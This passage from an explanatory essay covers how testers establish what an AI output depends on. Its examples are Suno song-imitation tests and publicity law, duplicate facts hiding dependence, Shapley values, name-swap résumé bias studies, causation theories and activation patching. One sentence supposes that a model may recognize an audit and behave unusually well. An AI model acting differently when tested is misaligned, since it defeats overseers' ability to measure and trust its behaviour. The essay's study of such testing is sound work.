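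Every song should have the same lyrics, written by the tester, since lyrics that mention the artist would give the answer away. The listeners shouldn't see the titles or cover pictures either. They should also hear some little-known recordings by the real artist. If they can't recognize the artist in those, their failure to do so in Suno's songs isn't evidence against imitation.

The table shows five invented results. The figures are the share of listeners who choose the artist under test.

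| Artist's name | Tags alone | Other artist's name | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | The songs don't sound recognizably like the artist |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The tags are enough to evoke the artist, and the name adds nothing |
| 60% | 25% | 25% | The name adds something specific to the artist |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | The tags evoke the artist to some extent, and the name adds more |
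| 40% | 25% | 40% | Either artist's name has this effect, so it isn't specific to the one under test |

The first result would support Suno's account if the test was large enough. With 100 songs from each prompt and one listener per song, the smallest difference between two prompts that the test can reliably detect is about 17 percentage points. With 400 songs from each prompt, it is about 9. Playing the same 20 songs to hundreds of listeners would be a poor substitute for using more songs, because one song that happens to sound like the artist could produce the whole effect.

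If all three prompts score 60 percent, Suno has described its software correctly, but the songs still sound like the artist. This could happen if one musician dominates a genre. Someone who asks for Hawaiian folk with a ukulele may get a song close to Kamakawiwo'ole's even if they didn't want that.

When only the artist's name scores 60 percent, the plaintiffs are right that the name does more than select a genre. The result still wouldn't establish that Suno trained its model on the artist's recordings, for the reason Nicolay's case illustrates. The tags users see may also be shorter than the text the model receives. Suno could settle this by disclosing the exact text. If entering that text without the name also gives 60 percent, the resemblance comes from a detailed description. If it gives 25 percent, the name must reach the model in some other way.

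The test includes another artist's name to detect effects that don't depend on which person is named. For example, Suno might respond to any name in a prompt by producing songs that sound more like old records. If the artist under test recorded in the 1970s, more listeners would then choose that artist even when the prompt named someone else.

Some artists may not share their tags with anyone else. Hundreds of bands could share "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock," but very few play late-1980s alternative rock with accordion and fiddle. If Suno's software gives nearly every musician a different description, the description identifies the musician almost as well as the name did. The tester should start by entering a few thousand names and counting how many lead to the same tags as another name.

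The test also has to cover many artists, chosen in advance. Suno's software might handle Taylor Swift's name very differently from a session saxophonist's, so testing one would tell us little about the other. Running the same prompts on version 6 and an older version would help show whether the change in training data made a difference, although Suno may have changed other things at the same time.

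### What publicity law asks

None of these results would decide the lawsuit by itself. Publicity law differs from state to state, but the central questions are usually whether people can identify the plaintiff and whether the defendant used the plaintiff's identity for commercial gain without permission. It generally doesn't matter whether the defendant copied or trained on the plaintiff's work, although that is crucial in copyright cases such as those in Munich.

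Two older cases show that imitating a particular person requires little copying. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to pursue a claim against Ford over a commercial in which another singer imitated her voice. The commercial contained no recording of Midler. In *White v. Samsung*, from 1992, the same court allowed a claim by Vanna White, a presenter of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, over a Samsung advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and jewelry next to a game board like the one on the show. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, and the advertisement didn't name her, but viewers could tell that it referred to her.

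The musicians suing Suno cite White's case, and they may have had Midler's in mind too. They saved the voice from a song Suno made with the prompt "The Chicks" and had it sing a Ford jingle.

Under this approach, an artist whom 60 percent of listeners recognize has good evidence that they are identifiable, even if the tags alone produce the same result. But Suno would then have a strong argument that the resemblance is only in style, which nobody owns. The plaintiffs accept that they have no rights in any genre. Suno also argues that letting musicians sue over style would create "a shadow state law IP regime" alongside federal copyright law, which deliberately leaves style unprotected.

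A result of 25 percent for all three prompts would seriously weaken the claim that the songs imitate the musicians. It might not end the case, because the plaintiffs also object to Suno making their names a working part of a product it sells, and a listening test can't settle that dispute. On this argument, typing a name into Suno differs from searching for it on a streaming service, where it leads to the musician's own recordings. Suno replies that the user chooses the prompt, and that using a name as shorthand for a sound is protected speech. Its lawyers compare it to a producer in a studio asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe."

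A blind test of the sound alone may also be stricter than the law requires. White was identifiable mostly because of the game board beside the robot, and the plaintiffs make a similar argument about Suno's descriptions and cover pictures. They concede that a blue bandana doesn't identify anyone by itself, but say it points to Snoop Dogg when it comes with a smooth West Coast rap. A tester could allow for this by repeating the experiment with the pictures and descriptions included and any names removed.

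On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court said that using someone's voice without permission to profit from its commercial appeal can infringe that person's publicity rights. A well-known anime voice actor had sued TikTok's operator over more than 180 videos with an AI clone of his voice. He lost because the videos were already gone, so the court did not decide whether they had infringed his rights. According to The Tokyo Ticker, Japan's emerging guidance focuses on whether people recognize the person and whether someone is profiting from the use.

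One claim against Suno does depend on what happened during training. The plaintiffs also rely on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect voiceprints. They allege that Suno measured and stored features of individual singers' voices, such as pitch and breathing, when it prepared its training data. Typing names into the finished product can't establish this, because a song could sound exactly like a singer whose voice Suno never measured separately, and Suno could have stored measurements of a singer's voice even if the singer's name has no effect on the output. To prove the claim, the plaintiffs would need evidence from Suno's code and records.

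## When does an unchanged output hide a real dependence?

An unchanged output hides a dependence when something else can supply the same information as the source that the tester removed. For example, a second passage may contain the same fact, or the hobbies on a résumé may reveal the same thing about the applicant as the name did. In one test on long documents that repeat facts, about half of the correct answers from four models stayed the same when testers removed one copy of the fact, but changed when they removed every known copy.

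A test can also miss a dependence if the model recognizes the audit and behaves unusually well, or if the test is small and misses the effect by chance. The first of Young and Matthews' two studies of pain treatment, for instance, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. But more data doesn't help when another source produces the same output in place of the removed one, because the true effect of the removal is then zero.

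### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose a user gives a model a company's annual report and asks for last year's revenue. A table (passage A) and the summary (passage B) both list it as $40 million. The figure appears nowhere else in the report, and the model did not learn it in training.

| Passages in the context | Does the model answer "$40 million"? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| Only A | Yes |
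| Only B | Yes |
| Neither | No |

An output can be overdetermined, meaning that passage A and passage B are each enough to produce it. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, so each seems to have no effect, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, handle this better. The tester adds the passages one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If v is the probability of the answer with the passages in parentheses, then

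value of A = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

Passage A raises the probability that the model produces the figure from 0 to 1 if it is added first, but adds nothing if it is added after B, which has already supplied the figure. Averaging over the two orders gives A a value of ½. B's value is also ½, so the two values sum to the passages' full effect. If the model could produce the figure from memory 60 percent of the time, each passage's value would be only 0.2.

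Shapley values have two drawbacks here. First, the number of combinations doubles with each added document, so 20 documents have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Second, copying reduces the credit assigned to the original source. If nine websites copy a newspaper's story and the model receives all ten versions, the newspaper's value is one tenth, even though all ten versions depend on its reporting.

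### Removing one copy or all of them

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often copies cause this problem. For each question about a long document, they searched the document for other places that gave the facts needed for the answer. In one survey report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appeared in two charts and two sentences. In the main sample, 19.5 percent of questions had a copy outside the passage that the dataset's creators had marked as the source. A language model labeled the copies, and human reviewers found that it had missed some, so the true share may be closer to 30 percent. Copies were most common in financial reports, where they affected 14 of 26 questions in a larger sample.

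Yuan and colleagues then covered the marked passage, always leaving a copy elsewhere in the input, and asked four models the question again. The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Marked passage covered | Every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
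| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was removed, but not when every copy was removed. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain the result. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test. Some answers stayed correct even after every known copy was removed because the fact was still visible, for instance in a figure.

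Copies can also make a safeguard withhold correct answers. One proposed method covers the passage that a model cites and withholds the answer if it doesn't change, assuming that the model didn't use the passage. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the marked passage, this method would withhold 86 percent of its correct answers to these questions. ContextCite has a milder version of the problem, giving the marked passage about a third of the usual score when the input contained a copy.

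Testers can address this by removing all the copies together, but they have to find them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model describe the fact, search for passages that might contain it and check each one. Covering the passages it found reduced the share of surviving answers to 32 to 38 percent in three models. Covering every passage that contained the same number or key phrase worked better, but it hid three times as much of the document. It also changed whether the model answered correctly in 9.5 percent of comparison questions, whose facts had no known copy, compared with 3.3 percent for the search-and-check method.

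A model can still draw on its memory when the whole context is removed. Abbas and colleagues tested whether removal could distinguish claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages. Given one claim of each kind, the method ranked them correctly 54 to 67 percent of the time when it removed one passage at a time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing the whole context raised this to 62 to 75 percent.

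### Copies in the training data

Copies are harder to remove from training data because a popular work may have thousands of them, and nobody has a complete list. For example, a developer who deleted the first *Harry Potter* novel would probably leave many of its best-known sentences in online reviews and study guides.

Duplicates can also make counterfactual memorization look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their models on a random quarter of the documents. Suppose that a text has n near-duplicates and that training on any one copy teaches a model as much as training on all of them. The models trained without the text will often have seen a duplicate instead, so

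measured memorization = effect of having at least one copy × (¾)ⁿ.

If having at least one copy raises accuracy by 27 percentage points, the measured effect is about 20 points with one duplicate and 1.5 points with ten. A developer who removes the original from the full dataset but keeps the duplicates would find no effect.

Similar texts can hide a dependence even if they aren't copies. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of the model's gain on a scientific paper apparently came from similar papers, so removing only that paper would have left that much of the gain.

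Removing near-duplicates as a group helps, but the tester has to decide which texts belong in the group. If the tester removes a novel and all its long quotations, the model may be unable to recite the text but still know the ending from a plot summary. Its recitation therefore depends on the removed copies, while its account of the plot also depends on the summary. Cohen's clean-room standard would require removing the summary too.

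### What a résumé reveals without a name

A name swap can leave the output unchanged because the rest of the document reveals the same information. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. The models identified both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the list of languages alone, and it identified gender mostly from activities, volunteering and hobbies.

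A résumé might have a Malay name and also list languages that suggest the applicant is Malay. If a model disadvantages Malay applicants, swapping the name might not change its output, because the model could still infer ethnicity from the languages. Either cue would be enough to produce the result, so the tester might wrongly conclude that ethnicity didn't matter.

In this experiment, the group associated with the added details did seem to matter. Eighteen models compared each résumé with a version that lacked the details, and they favored the details associated with Chinese men most often. The gap between the highest and lowest group win rates averaged about 6.5 percentage points. Some details, such as membership of a robotics club, might suggest useful skills. But in a smaller test of four models, the résumés differed only in the stated language, and all four models still chose the Chinese-associated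 version most often, although none of the job ads asked for a particular language.

However, recognizing an applicant's background doesn't always affect a model's decision. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave all 620 résumés the same language entry and varied only the description of community work, activities and interests. Models identified the intended background in 75.7 percent of cases. They always did so when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent when the clues were faintest. Yet any score difference between minority and Anglo applicants that was shared across models was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted everyone, so those models' yes-or-no decisions could not have revealed a bias.

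The two studies differ in their countries, models and clues, so it's unclear why only Tan and colleagues found a consistent preference. The form of the question can affect the result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing a tie, one comparison seemed to show severe discrimination, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. The difference disappeared when the models could declare a tie. But Tan and colleagues allowed ties in their direct comparisons, so forced choice doesn't explain the preferences they found there.

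A name can also leave traces in text a model writes. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from the same 30 job profiles under 40 names. They then removed the names, neutralized gendered word endings and trained a simple program to predict from word counts whether the original name was male or female. It was right 82.5 percent of the time for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft," a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The program could barely distinguish German from Turkish names.

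If an employer removed the names from these résumés before screening, the screening model would never receive a name, but the applicant's name would still have influenced the text it evaluated. (A musician's name could affect Suno's songs in a similar way, through the tags that replace it.) Leininger and colleagues didn't test whether these differences in wording affect hiring decisions. To find out, a tester would have to swap the name before the résumé is written and check whether the decision changes.

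Song and colleagues hid the shop's name. This method has the same weakness, because a product listing might still reveal the shop through its layout or a store brand.

### Which of two sources caused the output?

Even after the tester knows that the revenue answer depends on the two passages together, it may matter which one the model used, for instance if it cited only A. The model may have combined both passages, or it may have taken the figure from A, with B as an unused backup. Philosophers call the second case preemption. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright, in which two fires approach a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Most people would call fire A the cause, although fire B would have destroyed the house anyway.

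Removing passages can't distinguish combined use from a backup, because both give the same answers in the first table and the same Shapley values. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about covering passages. Theories of actual causation, which try to define what caused a particular event, also take into account the process that led to it.

David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. If the model used both passages and either was enough, the answer doesn't depend on anything that came from A alone or B alone, so neither counts as a cause under Lewis's theory. If the model used A and B was a backup, the result depends on when B was ruled out. If finding the figure in A ruled out B early on, the answer depends on a later step that depends on A, so A counts as a cause. But if B could have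 taken over until the last moment, as fire B could, there is no such chain, and the theory fails to identify A as a cause.

Something passes Wright's test if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes later theories that build on this idea.) Passage A, the question and the model are together enough to produce the answer, but the question and the model alone are not, so A passes. B passes for the same reason, which seems right if the model used both. A passage that was only a backup to A would also pass, unless the set had to include the condition that the model had not already found the figure in A. The backup would then fail, because that condition was false. The tester therefore needs to know what happened inside the model before applying the test.

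Halpern and Pearl use equations to describe how events depend on one another, and they ask whether the answer would depend on A if some other things had been different. The answer would have depended on A if B had been missing, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning, B is also a cause if the model used both passages. To exclude a passage that was only a backup, they add variables for intermediate steps, here whether the model took the figure from A or from B. B must still be able to produce the answer when these steps stay as they were, which it can't do if the model took nothing from it.

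*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a simpler rule, under which the tester may hold other things fixed as they actually were but may not change them. If the model used both passages, removing A while B stays in place has no effect, so A alone is not a cause. Removing both changes the answer, so A and B together are the cause. If B was a backup, the tester holds fixed the fact that the model took nothing from B and then removes A. The answer disappears, so A is a cause.

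| Theory | The model used both passages, and either was enough | The model used A, with B as a backup |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Lewis | Neither is a cause | A, if B was ruled out early enough; otherwise neither |
| Wright | Both are causes | A, if the conditions include B's actual route to the answer |
| Halpern and Pearl | Both are causes | A |
| Halpern (2015) | A and B together | A |

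The theories disagree most when the model used both passages. When B was only a backup, most of them can identify A as the cause, but only if the tester already knows that the model didn't use B. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was, and that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate this principle. A citation to A would be weak evidence, since models sometimes cite passages they didn't use, so better evidence has to come from inside the model.

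### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching looks for such evidence by copying some of a model's internal calculations from one run into another. Van Dort and Heuss used it to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation:

1. They asked a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a document that contained the answer, and saved the model's activations (the numbers that its components calculate for each token).
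2. They asked the same question with an irrelevant document of similar structure, so that the model had no reason to cite it.
3. They repeated the run with the irrelevant document but replaced one component's activations with those from the relevant run.
4. They measured how far this moved the model toward starting a citation and away from ending the sentence.

For the measurement, let L be the model's raw score for an opening bracket minus its raw score for a period. Then

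share restored = (L after patching − L with irrelevant document) / (L with relevant document − L with irrelevant document).

If L is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises it from −2 to 1 restores half of the difference. Van Dort and Heuss also patched in the other direction, copying activations from the irrelevant run into the relevant one to see which components were necessary.

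Disrupting one important component removed more than 60 percent of the preference for citing, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. This suggests that the model cites only when several conditions hold at once.

Overdetermination produces the opposite pattern, because disrupting one of two sufficient routes leaves the output unchanged, while restoring either one is enough to recover it. Testing in both directions is therefore worthwhile. Someone without access to the activations can do something similar with the text by starting with neither passage and adding one. In the revenue example, adding A produces the answer, which shows that A is sufficient but not that the model used A when B was also there.

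Replacing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model apparently marks names that have already appeared in the document. The activations at the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss would expect if the model cited documents because it had used them. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the experiment can't show which document supplied it.

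To check their results, they strengthened the identified components by 20 percent, which fixed more than 90 percent of missing citations in a set of simple questions. Weakening the necessary components by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

Patching can also run into overdetermination inside the network, because other components may compensate for the one the researcher alters. If one component carries the revenue figure from passage A and another can fetch it from passage B, disrupting the first may change nothing because the second takes over. Halpern's 2015 definition suggests holding the second at its values from the original run. If disrupting the first then changes the answer, A was a cause.

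But the researcher would need to know which components to hold fixed, and the model might never produce the resulting combination of old and new activations by itself. Van Dort and Heuss didn't attempt this, and they acknowledge that their method finds important components but not the routes between them. Their main analysis also covers only one small model, one document and one sentence template. Activation patching requires access to the model's internals, so outside users of most commercial chatbots can't use it.
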